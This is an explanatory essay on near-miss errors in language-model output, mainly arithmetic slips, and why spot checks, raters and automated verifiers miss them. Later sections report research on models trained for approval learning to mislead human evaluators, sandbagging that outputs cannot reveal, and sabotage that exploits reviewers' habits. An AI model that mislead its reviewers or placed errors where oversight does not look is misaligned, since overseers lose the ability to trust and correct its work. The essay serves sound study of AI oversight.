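# Near-miss errors in AI output and how they get past spot checks

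## Near-miss errors and spot checks

A near-miss error is a wrong output that passes the surface checks a reviewer is likely to make. For example, suppose someone asks a language model (a program that has learned to write from large amounts of text) for the product 7,384 × 6,529, and it answers 48,270,136. The correct answer is 48,210,136.

Most people who receive that number will look it over rather than redo the multiplication. It has eight digits, which is right for two factors of this size. Rounding gives 7,000 × 6,500 = 45,500,000, which is close, and rounding less coarsely gives 7,400 × 6,500 = 48,100,000, which is closer. The factors end in 84 and 29, which multiply to 2,436, so the answer has to end in 36, and it does. Yet the answer is off by 60,000, or about 0.12%, because the ten-thousands digit is a 7 instead of a 1, an error that none of these checks can detect.

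Surface features are properties that a person can check without redoing the work, such as magnitude, length, format, tone, and first and last digits. A spot check is a review of a sample of outputs, or of a few parts of one output, instead of all of it. Looking at a few surface features is a small spot check. A conspicuous error is a wrong output that fails at least one of these surface checks. *AI-rithmetic* (2026), a study of the mistakes that models make in long additions, includes extreme cases in which the model's answer ran to thousands of digits, so a person could reject it without doing the addition.

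The example is hypothetical, but small models do make errors like it. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) includes a hand inspection of small models' mistakes in four-digit multiplication, and one category of mistake is a single wrong digit. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small open models 16,991 multiplication problems and no calculator. When one of them, Qwen3.5-2B, was wrong, it missed the true product by 1.1% on average. Commercial models do better at this and often pass large multiplications to a calculating tool, so near-miss errors do more harm outside arithmetic today. Arithmetic is still a useful example because anyone can work out the right answer.

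### What counts as near depends on the check

A reviewer can find the error by independent recomputation, which means multiplying 7,384 by 6,529 without looking at the model's answer and then comparing the two results. Comparing the remainders after dividing by nine also exposes it. Whether a wrong answer is a near miss therefore depends partly on how the reviewer checks answers.

People do use these quick checks. *Evidence for Automatic, Stimulus Driven, Arithmetic Processing of Single-digit Multiplication Problems* (Keha, Klotsvog and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which people judged whether an equation was true and mostly reported that they had not calculated the answer. *Age-Related Differences in Plausibility-Checking Strategies During Arithmetic Problem Verification Tasks* (Hinault, Tiberghien and Lemaire, 2015) describes an experiment in which 26 young and 26 older adults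 marked products as true or false. Some wrong products broke a familiar rule. For example, 5 × 31 = 158 cannot be right because a multiple of five ends in 0 or 5. Others, such as 5 × 26 = 140, broke no rule. Participants took about 2.5 seconds to reject products that broke both the rule for fives and the odd/even rule, and about 5 seconds to reject those that broke neither.

Accuracy was also lower for wrong products that broke no rule. The detection rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer flags after examining them, was between 81% and 89% for these products, compared with 95% or higher in every condition for products that broke a rule. Detection rates need to be read alongside the false alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer flags as wrong, because someone who rejects everything detects every error. On correct multiples of five, the false alarm rate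 was 2.5% for the young adults and 6.4% for the older ones.

People also adjust their shortcuts to the errors they meet. *Executive Functions and Strategic Aspects of Arithmetic Performance* (Lemaire, 2010) describes an experiment by Lemaire and Lynne Reder in which participants rejected 4 × 38 = 153 faster than 4 × 38 = 154. The true product is 152, so only the first answer fails the odd/even check. Participants relied on that check more when 80% of the problems contained an error it could catch. These were timed tasks with small numbers, so the percentages probably don't apply to a lawyer reviewing a brief. Still, a reviewer who has mostly seen obvious errors has likewise learned to rely on a quick look.

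Programs that check answers can also let near misses through, though not always the ones that fool people. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) reports a test of four such programs on answers that were wrong by exactly one. Three programs rejected all of them. The fourth rejected them all when the correct answer was below 10,000 and accepted them all when it was 10,000 or more, because it allowed a relative error of one part in ten thousand. For the product above, that program would accept any answer within about 4,800 of the correct one. It would reject 48,270,136, which fools a person at a glance, but accept 48,214,136.

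Near-miss errors outside arithmetic follow the same pattern. A citation can name real authors, a real journal and a likely year for an article that those authors never wrote. A quotation can come from the right document but reverse its meaning. A US auditing standard warns that confirming recorded debts "cannot be relied on to reveal unrecorded receivables". If "cannot" were changed to "can", the sentence would still sound like an auditing standard. In code, a function might apply a discount to orders above $100 when the rule covers orders of $100 or more. The function would still run, and only a test with an order of exactly $100 would catch the error.

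Mathematical arguments can fail this way too. In *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026), an account of working with AI, a mathematician writes that a subtly wrong reduction "looks exactly like one that is right". He adds that a solver that returns nothing because of a numerical defect looks just like one that returns nothing because no solution exists. In the survey behind Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), AI solutions that are "almost right, but not quite" ranked first among developers' frustrations.

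### Three ways an error comes to look correct

Most errors that pass every quick check can be explained without assuming an intent to deceive. For example, the wrong answer 48,270,136 for 7,384 × 6,529 can arise in ordinary calculation. In long multiplication, each digit of the answer comes from a column of small products plus a carry from the column to its right. The units digit here depends on one small product, 4 × 9, while the ten-thousands digit depends on thirteen of the sixteen. Its column adds up to 8 × 6 + 3 × 5 + 7 × 2 = 77, and the carry of 14 brings the total to 91, which leaves a 1 and sends a 9 to the next column. If the calculation gets 97 instead of 91, the digit becomes a 7, but the carry is still 9 and every other digit comes out right.

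In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), Bai, Pres and colleagues trained small networks on problems of this size. Under standard training, the networks soon learned the two lowest digits and the leading digit, and later the hundreds digit. They never learned the four digits in between, which include the ten-thousands place. Making the network larger did not help. A different training method, which starts with written-out steps and gradually removes them, brought a small network to 100% accuracy, so the failure came from the training method and not the network's size. *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* (2024) offers a similar explanation, that simple rules using few digits work well at the two ends of a product and badly in the middle.

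Researchers have seen part of such a mechanism inside a larger model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, now an old model, added 36 and 59. One path of computation estimated the rough size of the sum and another worked out its last digit, which are the two things a hurried reviewer looks at. This match between what a model computes and what reviewers check is far from universal. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) reports that two Llama 2 models confidently got the first digit of 592 × 392 right but could not get the last, which only takes 2 × 2, so anyone who checks last digits would catch the error.

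Review can also make near misses a larger share of the remaining errors. If 80 of 100 wrong answers are conspicuous and 20 are near misses, a reviewer who removes 90% of the conspicuous errors and 10% of the near misses leaves 8 conspicuous errors and 18 near misses. The share of near misses rises from a fifth to more than two thirds, although no answer has changed. Training can increase it further because it changes what the model produces next. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that training AI systems for human approval concentrates the remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Their argument concerns AI systems that do safety research. It is based on incentives rather than measurement, and it does not require the system to intend anything.

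Finally, someone can make an error look correct on purpose. A fraudulent bookkeeper does this, and so would an AI system trying to sabotage a project, a possibility that Bowkis and colleagues explicitly set aside. Researchers also do it when they insert planted errors, whose locations they know, to measure a detection rate. A natural error is one that a model or person made in ordinary work.

Reviewers can't tell from the finished answer which of these origins an error had, but the origin affects where they should look. Errors from calculation cluster where the calculation is hard. Selection leaves errors wherever earlier reviewers did not look, and a saboteur who learns the reviewers' habits can move errors to places they don't check. Findings about errors of one origin may not apply to those of another. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) distinguishes misleading output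 that emerges from normal training from the kind researchers deliberately induce, and concludes that success at detecting the induced kind is a poor benchmark for detecting the other.

### How people and programs check model output

A reviewer is a person who judges whether an output is correct. Many reviewers are raters, whose judgements are used to train or score a model. In the standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. They then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher predicted rewards, while limiting how far it drifts from its starting point. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that comparisons replace absolute scores in this method, and that the reward is human judgement or a learned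 stand-in for it.

If a rater prefers 48,270,136 to a refusal, the reward model learns from that preference as readily as from a sound one. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes RLHF as especially useful for intuitions that people can easily express but can't easily formalize. Multiplication is the opposite case, because the rule is simple and a person's impression of an eight-digit product is a poor guide to whether it is correct.

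For tasks with a definite answer, developers can take the reward from a verifier, a program or model that judges outputs automatically. Many verifiers compare the final answer with a stored reference. The survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that rule-based verifiers reject an average of 7% to 14% of correct answers in mathematics. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, usually rejected because they differed from the reference in language, formatting or notation. Such responses are the reverse of near-miss errors, since they are correct despite looking wrong.

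Language models used as verifiers also differ in strictness. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that, on research tasks, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1 Pro Preview often accepted partial reasoning or near-matches, while Claude Opus 4.7 stayed strict about facts and format.

The literature on verifiers uses "false positive" in two opposite senses. *Where the Verifier Fails* uses it for a wrong answer that the program accepts, while *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an economist's account of proving results with AI agents, uses it for an objection to something that was fine. The terms "detection rate" and "false alarm rate" avoid the confusion.

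Once a model is in use, people check its output through audits, code review, editing or a sign-off before release, but they can rarely check all of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company with a policy of doubling its engineers' output with AI tools. By April 2026 each developer was completing 2.09 times as many pull requests (proposed changes to code, which colleagues normally review) as before the policy. Bowkis and colleagues expect this kind of volume to make reviewers hurry, and so miss more errors in the work they do check.

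Financial auditors have long worked under the same constraint. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, the US body that oversees company auditors, defines audit sampling as applying a procedure to less than 100 percent of the items. Auditors can avoid the resulting uncertainty only by examining every item, and the standard is based on the premise that this is seldom worth the cost and time.

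### Two ways a spot check fails

A wrong output can get past a spot check because it is never sampled, or because a reviewer examines it and misses the error. Auditors use the term "sampling risk" for the danger that a sample misrepresents the whole. "Nonsampling risk" includes the failure to recognise a misstatement in a document the auditor has examined. According to the PCAOB standard, that failure would make the procedure ineffective even if the auditor examined every item.

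A spot check catches an error only if the error is in the sample and the reviewer notices it, so the two probabilities multiply. If a company reviews a random tenth of its outputs, and its reviewers detect 30% of the near-miss errors they examine, a given near-miss error has a 3% chance of being caught. Reviewing every output would raise that chance only to 30%, so the right number of outputs to sample depends on the detection rate as well as on how rare errors are. Random sampling picks up conspicuous and near-miss errors in proportion to their numbers, but reviewers detect a smaller share of the near-miss errors.

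Both failures also occur within a single output. A reviewer of the product above may never look at the ten-thousands digit, or may look at the 7 and see nothing wrong with it. *Theorist Toolbox* describes numerical checks that ran with only one random seed, that is, on one set of simulated draws. Such a check can confirm a claim that other draws would have contradicted. The paper also warns of a flawed step that both the AI proposing a proof and the AI verifying it accept, in which case the verifier examines the error and misses it. It adds that a verifier's failure to break a claim does not certify the claim.

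If a team reviews 200 outputs and flags none, the sample may have contained few errors, or it may have contained a dozen that the reviewers missed. Planting errors in the sample can show which happened, provided the planted errors are as hard to see as the natural ones.

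## What wrong answers from language models look like

Researchers can measure how many errors are near misses by giving models problems with known answers. Six Google researchers did this with addition in *AI-rithmetic*. For every length from 1 to 100 digits, they drew 100 pairs of random numbers, asked seven models for each sum, and told them to write just the answer. They counted a response as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it. Even with this lenient grading, accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, except for a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Most models were already making some errors at 20 digits.

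All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so their error rates are out of date, and the kinds of error they made are more useful. For every model that worked without code, the researchers could trace more than half of the mistakes to two kinds of slip in ordinary column addition.

### Close carries and shifted numbers

A close carry error happens in a column whose digits, plus any incoming carry, add up to 9 or 10, since a column carries a 1 to the left once it reaches 10. In 4,283 + 3,516, the columns add up to 9, 9, 7 and 7 from right to left, so the answer is 7,799. A model that wrongly carries a 1 out of the tens column writes 7,899. The opposite error can occur in 4,263 + 3,546, where the tens column adds up to exactly 10. The answer is 7,809, but a model that drops the carry writes 7,709. Both wrong answers have the right length, first digit and last digit, and are off by a little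 over 1%.

In a misalignment error, the model adds the right digits in the wrong columns. If 4,283 slips one place to the left, the sum becomes 42,830 + 3,516 = 46,346. In the study, an answer counted as misaligned if at least its first six digits matched the sum produced by a shift of up to ten places in either direction. A random answer would pass that test about 0.002% of the time.

When a model misaligns the digits of two numbers it is adding, the answer usually doesn't look nearly right. The extra digit is obvious in a four-digit sum. Nobody would notice a 61st digit in a 60-digit sum without counting, but the start of the answer is usually wrong too, because the first digit of one number isn't added to anything. If the numbers begin with 5 and 3, the correct sum begins with 8 or 9, but shifting the first number one place to the left usually gives a sum that begins with 5.

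The two slips together account for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. These figures are not near-miss rates, because they include misalignments as well as close carries. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, but most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments. So although the two slips explain a larger share of errors for Gemini 2.5 Pro than for the other models, checking the first digits would catch most of its errors.

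The researchers also measured edit distance, the number of single-digit changes, insertions and deletions needed to turn the model's answer into the right one. For numbers of 40 to 80 digits, most models' mistakes fell into two groups, one close to the right answer with many close carry errors, and one far from it with many misalignments. Across all the models, 9,347 wrong answers contained only close carry errors and 8,081 contained only misalignments. Near misses were therefore a large part of the errors in this test, but nearly half of the errors were not subtle. Edit distance counts a wrong first digit as one change, the same as a wrong digit in the middle, so a few answers in the close group would fail a check of size.

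Comparing remainders after dividing by nine always catches a single close carry error, because adding or removing a power of ten changes the remainder by 1. It never catches a pure misalignment, because shifting a number leaves its remainder unchanged. For example, 7,799 and 46,346 both leave 5. Checking the size of the answer is good at catching misalignments but not close carry errors, so a quick verifier for sums needs both checks.

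### Which sums go wrong

Models are more likely to get some sums wrong than others, and this is partly predictable. Models read text in tokens, chunks that can hold several characters. GPT-5 reads a long number in groups of three digits, with any leftover digits in a shorter group at the end, and it was more accurate on numbers whose length was a multiple of three. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, which seem to group digits the same way, tended to shift numbers by three places. The Gemini models seem to read digits one at a time and tended to shift numbers by one place.

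Errors at close carries are more random. About a fifth of the columns in a random sum are close carries, meaning that they add up to 9 or 10. The Google researchers assumed that a model has an independent chance p of an error at each one, so it gets n of them right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, a model gets a sum of about 75 digits, with 15 close carries, right 86% of the time. This formula fitted Gemma 3 27B best. Several other models made fewer errors than it predicts at the last close carry, which suggests that they handle the lowest digits better. A reviewer could count the close carries in each sum and sample the sums with the most.

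*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why close carries are hard. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 10,000 addition problems, each with three ten-digit numbers. At the fifth digit from the left, 657 of the 705 wrong digits they analysed (93%) were off by exactly one.

Wen and colleagues explain the errors in terms of the carry into a column. Let r₁ be the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. In units of the current column, the columns to the right add up to Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + …, and the correct carry is Φ rounded down. If Φ is 1.5, the carry is 1, and a rough estimate of Φ also gives 1. If Φ is 1.98, the carry is still 1, but an estimate that is 0.03 too high gives 2. Wen and colleagues found that errors are most common where Φ is near a whole number and almost vanish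 halfway between. This pattern fits a model that estimates Φ with a random error whose standard deviation is about 0.05. Such a model would get the carry wrong about a third of the time when Φ is 1.98 and practically never when it is 1.5. The standard deviation grew to 0.12 for sums of four numbers and 0.25 for sums of five.

In one of their examples, the model was given 651,507,672,825 + 369,229,089,834 + 294,552,136,401 and answered 1,315,289,000,060. The correct sum is 1,315,288,899,060. The model's answer has the right length, the right first six digits and the right last three, and it is off by less than one part in ten million. The digits to the right of the millions column add up to 899,060, which is slightly too small to carry into the millions, but the model carried a 1 anyway.

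An answer can also have nearly all the right digits but be far off in value. Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, had Llama 3 8B add seven small numbers 5,000 times. Most wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. In tests with four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last. If the right answer is 833, the model is more likely to write 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. Someone could easily accept 823. But 633 is 24% too low, and anyone who estimates the sum will reject it, even though its last digit is right.

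### Whether the first and last digits survive

People often check the result of a multiplication by looking at its first and last digits, so it matters whether models get those digits right. The evidence is fairly consistent for first digits but conflicting for last digits.

*Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) includes a test on ten products of two five-digit numbers. Llama 2-13B gave the correct first digit an average probability of 0.86 and the correct last digit only 0.13. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 0.99 and 0.22. The researchers think rounding explains the high first-digit probabilities, since 592 × 392 is close to 600 × 400 and a model can compute 6 × 4.

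Checking last digits would catch most of those models' errors on long products, but almost none of the errors made by the small networks that Bai and colleagues trained on four-digit multiplication, because those networks learned both ends of the product. They got about 81% of digits right but only about 1% of whole answers. Each eight-digit product had an average of one and a half wrong digits, nearly all of them in the middle. Some errors were in the second digit, where a careful estimate might catch them. Even so, the networks readily produced near misses, though no reviewer had any part in shaping them.

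The order in which the digits are written may explain some of the conflict. Llama 2 and Mistral write numbers from left to right, so the last digit comes after any mistakes in the middle, whereas the small networks wrote it first. In the 2024 study, Llama 2-13B's probability for the correct last digit rose from 0.13 to 0.43 when the model was given all the earlier digits. But 0.43 is still poor, and the last digit of a product doesn't depend on the earlier ones, so order can't fully explain the conflict. The small networks had also been trained on 80,800 examples of exactly this task.

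Bolton and colleagues, who tested models including some from 2026, found that when Qwen3.5-2B gets a digit of a product wrong, the wrong digit tends to be odd if the right one is odd and even if it is even. In the tens column, this was true of 92.7% of 3,542 wrong digits, against about 44% by chance. In the units column, it was true of 89.8%, against 79.1% by chance, a high baseline because most products are even. Checking whether a product should be odd or even would therefore catch only about one in ten of this model's wrong last digits. In the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns, the pattern disappeared, and most wrong digits were off by one.

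The odd/even pattern in the tens column was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 4. The formula for carries that fits addition didn't fit these products either. A rule of thumb about where errors occur in one model or operation may therefore not hold for another. In these results, the first digits are usually correct and the last digits are correct in some models, so raters have the most reason to check the middle digits.

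### How the middle goes wrong

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined the inner workings of four models, including Llama 3 8B, to see how they calculate. It found that they use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of partial rules that each lend a little support to some answers, rather than a general method or a memorised table of answers. For 226 − 68, for instance, one neuron (a single unit of the network) becomes active when the result is between 150 and 180, and it supports the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to remainders, such as whether the first number is even. The model gives the answer with the most combined support.

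To test this, the researchers switched off all the neurons that followed one kind of rule. Accuracy on problems where the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. The model still got most of these problems right, partly because several kinds of rule usually support the same answer and partly because some neurons don't respond to every problem their rule covers.

Many of these rules resemble the surface checks a hurried reviewer makes. Suppose a model's rules narrow 226 − 68 to a number between 150 and 180 that ends in 8. Then 158, 168 and 178 all qualify, and other rules must determine which one the model writes. If those rules are weak, the model may write 168, which is about the right size and has the right last digit. The example is hypothetical, but it fits what Nikankin and colleagues found when they compared 50 correct answers with 50 wrong ones. When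 the answer was wrong, plenty of rules still applied, but they gave the correct number slightly less support. The study covered only numbers that the models read as one token, up to about 1,000 in Llama 3, and the researchers chose the rule categories themselves.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's two paths for adding 36 + 59, one for the rough size and one for the last digit, could fail in the same way. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) describes the last-digit path as a kind of lookup table. One feature, a recurring pattern of activity in the network, responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and supports answers ending in 5. For a two-digit sum, an estimate within 4 of the true answer is then enough, because no other number that close to the estimate ends in 5.

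With longer numbers, the two paths leave many more possible answers. If one path fixes the last k digits and the other estimates the answer to within e, about 2e/10ᵏ numbers satisfy both. For 4,283 + 3,516, with one digit fixed and an estimate accurate to within 1%, that is about 16 numbers. For 7,384 × 6,529, with two digits fixed and an estimate accurate to within 60,000, it is about 1,200, including the wrong answer 48,270,136. Something else has to pick out the right number, and in column arithmetic that means getting the middle columns and their carries right. Anthropic traced a correct answer, so this account of how the middle digits go wrong is an inference.

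Asking the model how it calculated doesn't help. Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its answer of 95 by describing the school method of carrying the 1, but the researchers saw it use a different method internally. A rater who approves an answer because the explanation is sound may be approving a method that the model never used.

Other studies suggest that models store the parts of a number separately. Levy and Geva trained simple classifiers to read numbers from a model's internal activity. In Llama 3 8B, the classifiers recovered all the digits 91% of the time when they read each digit separately, and almost never when they tried to read the whole value at once. Separate storage would explain why so many errors affect a single digit. But editing one stored digit changed the output exactly as intended only 10% to 15% of the time, so the model probably stores numbers in other ways too. Kantamneni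 and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found numbers arranged along a helix, in which repeating patterns can represent the last digit while a separate structure represents size. A much smaller network in *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (2023) used different methods for the first, middle and last digits of a sum.

To test which part of the addition fails, Wen and colleagues read each column's digit sum and incoming carry from Qwen3-4B's internal activity and rebuilt the answer from them. When they substituted the true carry, 96.0% of digits were correct, compared with 90.5% when they substituted the true column sum, so the carry was the weaker part. A verifier could in principle use such internal signals to flag doubtful digits, but the gain so far is small. Their best settings for this model raised the share of fully correct sums from 28% to about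 33%.

Researchers disagree about why the middle digits of a product are so hard. Bai and colleagues attribute the difficulty to long-range dependencies, because each middle digit depends on many pairs of digits that are far apart in the text, and standard training never finds all the connections. When they also trained a small network to predict the running total at each step, it reached 99% accuracy. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty to layout, arguing that the digits are far apart only because the problem is written on a single line. On a two-dimensional grid, each step involves only neighbouring cells, and a model with 321 parameters (adjustable numbers) is enough. Under either explanation, the errors depend on how the model is trained or how the problem is laid out. They may therefore move when developers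 change the training or the format, so a list of risky digit positions needs fresh measurements for each new model.

### Calculators and copying errors

A model avoids many arithmetic errors when it passes the problem to a calculator. In *AI-rithmetic*, the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code usually wrote a short Python script and did much better than the other models. Its remaining errors came from not using the tool or from copying the tool's result incorrectly.

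Copying errors, where the model miscopies a tool's output into its answer, need a different check. Reading the code does not reveal them, because the script and its output are both correct. If the model changes one digit in the middle of a number, the answer still has the right size and the right first and last digits. But a program can compare the answer with the tool's output, digit by digit, for every response rather than a sample. If the developer logs tool calls, it is just as easy to find the cases where the model skipped the tool.

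Without tools, models still become less accurate at multiplication as the numbers get longer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that leading models stayed above 50% accuracy up to eight-digit multiplication, while smaller ones collapsed at four digits and all failed at 15. Addition with large numbers was much easier. These accuracy figures don't show how many wrong answers were near misses. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) cites earlier evidence that a small change in the numbers can turn a right answer into a wrong one, even when the model runs without randomness. A correct answer in a sample is therefore weak evidence that the model got a similar problem outside the sample right.

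### How far the pattern carries over

Outside arithmetic, the evidence consists of a few cases, with no measured rates like those for addition. In one case, Anthropic found that the feature for 6 plus 9, part of the lookup table Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for 36 + 59, was also active while the model was completing a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the correct year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 plus 9, the model wrote 1998. They caused this error deliberately, but it shows how a slip in arithmetic can produce a wrong date in a reference, where few readers would think to check a sum.

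In its account of the multiplication study, the University of Chicago suggests that long-range dependencies cause trouble throughout language modelling. If so, reviewers of long documents should look hardest at details that depend on several distant passages, such as a total that has to match figures from earlier pages. This is just a reasonable guess about where to sample, because the study tested only multiplication.

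Anthropic also traced a natural error. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a well-known paper in his field by other people. Asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it answered that it could not name one with confidence. The researchers found that the model declines such questions by default, but features for familiar names suppress this default. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to do so, and the model guessed. When they turned those features down far enough, the model declined.

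This false citation resembles the arithmetic errors in that its broad properties are right and one specific fact is wrong. The cause is different, though, and a paragraph has no equivalent of a column that adds up to 9. The case suggests that false citations may cluster around well-known names, which readers are also least likely to suspect. Anyone who samples citations should include the ones that look familiar.

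## Whether training and review leave behind the errors people miss

The slips described so far arise while a model works out its answer. Review and training then change which errors remain. Bowkis and colleagues expect training for human approval to leave the mistakes that people overlook. The model gets less reward for a mistake that human judges notice, so it makes that mistake less often, but it gets as much reward for a mistake they miss as for correct work, or more.

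Bowkis and colleagues also argue that AI systems can make mistakes no human colleague would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py" in a test for scheming, which reveals to the model taking it that it is being tested. They add that copies of one model tend to share the same faults, so ten papers that agree may all depend on one wrong assumption.

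The argument has limits, and Bowkis and colleagues point out some of them. They say that many errors in today's AI-written research are fairly easy to catch, and that in most fields later work exposes mistakes that reviewers missed. For example, a program with a hidden bug may crash when someone uses it. They worry about safety assessments, where the first sign of a mistake could be a disaster.

Deliberate error is a separate problem, but Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that outputs alone did not reliably distinguish deliberate failure from unintended failure.

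### What review does to a fixed set of errors

Suppose a batch of work contains 50 conspicuous errors and 50 near misses, and reviewers catch 90% of the conspicuous errors and 20% of the near misses. That leaves 5 conspicuous errors and 40 near misses. These numbers are invented, but near misses will make up a larger share of the errors after review than before it whenever reviewers catch a higher proportion of the conspicuous ones.

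| | Conspicuous | Near-miss | Total | Near-miss share | Share the next round catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 50 | 50 | 100 | 50% | 55% |
| After one round | 5 | 40 | 45 | 89% | 28% |
| After two rounds | 0.5 | 32 | 32.5 | 98% | 21% |

The first round removes 55% of the errors, but the second removes a smaller share of those that remain. Each round leaves 80% of the near misses and 10% of the conspicuous errors, so the ratio of near misses to conspicuous errors grows eightfold every time.

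Even 28% may be too high, since it depends on every near miss having a fresh 20% chance of being caught in each round. If reviewers always caught the same ten near misses and never the other forty, the second round would catch only 4.5 of the 45 remaining errors, or 10%. A second round is more useful if reviewers check the work in a different way.

Review of this kind is a filter, so the number of near misses still falls, here from 50 to 40 and then to 32.

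### What changes when approval shapes the output

The number of near misses can rise when someone replaces each rejected answer with another attempt. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a hard problem. Twelve are obviously wrong, three are near misses and one is right. A random pick is a near miss 3 times in 16. A judge who rejects the 12 obvious errors but can't tell the other four apart picks a near miss 3 times in 4. The chance of picking the right answer also rises, from 1 in 16 to 1 in 4.

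*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports a test like this on 120 programming problems. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 16 programs for each problem and also judged them, without seeing the tests that determined whether they worked. With a single program per problem, the judge's approval rate was 20 percentage points higher than the share of programs that passed the tests. With the judge's top choice of 16, the gap was 59 points, while the share that passed rose only from 27% to 29%. The test involved no training, and the judge only chose among programs already written.

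Training also makes the model more likely to produce whatever earned approval. To show that this happened, an experiment has to compare the model's wrong answers before and after training and find that reviewers approve more of them afterward. A high share of near misses after review isn't enough evidence, since filtering alone would produce it.

### An experiment with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. The researchers trained two small models to win approval and measured how well people judged the models' answers before and after the training.

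One model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could consult the passage but had far too little time to read it all. The other model wrote programs. Evaluators had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. The researchers hired 35 people for the reading task and ten students with Python experience for the programming task, and paid them more for correct judgements.

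| Task and source of the reward | Wrong judgements, before and after training | Wrong answers approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of this task | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, passing two easy tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

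Evaluators' approval of the model's output rose by 6 to 14 points after the model was trained, while correctness hardly changed. In the first reading experiment, evaluators did worse than chance when judging output from the trained model. They used the full three minutes on output from both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they weren't putting in less effort.

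The errors also changed. Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves. Afterwards they were more consistent, and the evidence the model made up was more convincing.

The programming task resembles a spot check most closely. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. Before this training, wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but afterward some passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. In one example, such a program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, yet evaluators easily found its mistake.

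The researchers warned that spot-checking a few examples may not expose this problem, because developers are people too and can make the same misjudgements.

### What the critique leaves standing

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, meant to build on this work but found serious problems in its code. In the reading task, the reward model was given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. The code also cut the passages so short that the model being trained usually didn't have enough information to answer either. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the examples had this problem. When the three researchers reran the original setup, the trained models each gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

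They then corrected one experiment, the reading task with general chat preferences. They gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had ended near 50% in the original study. When they kept the newer model but withheld the full passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing passages explain why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but the original fall in accuracy must also have depended on the older model or some other detail.

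The original researchers replied that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators also work with limited information. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentioned these choices, which they consider bugs.

The critics did not repeat the human evaluation, the other reading experiment or the programming task. The code for the programming task cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. Even the corrected model was wrong 28% of the time, and nobody measured how often people would catch those errors.

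The experiment therefore does not give good support to the study's broad claim that standard RLHF makes models better at misleading people. It does support a narrower claim, that people approved more of these models' wrong answers after training in which the reward came, in each case, from a check that could not establish whether the answer was right. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this study shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

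### Raters who cannot see the facts

Missing information was a flaw in the reading experiment, but it is unavoidable in some real settings. A customer who asks a shopping assistant whether a television has 8K resolution may have no way to check the reply.

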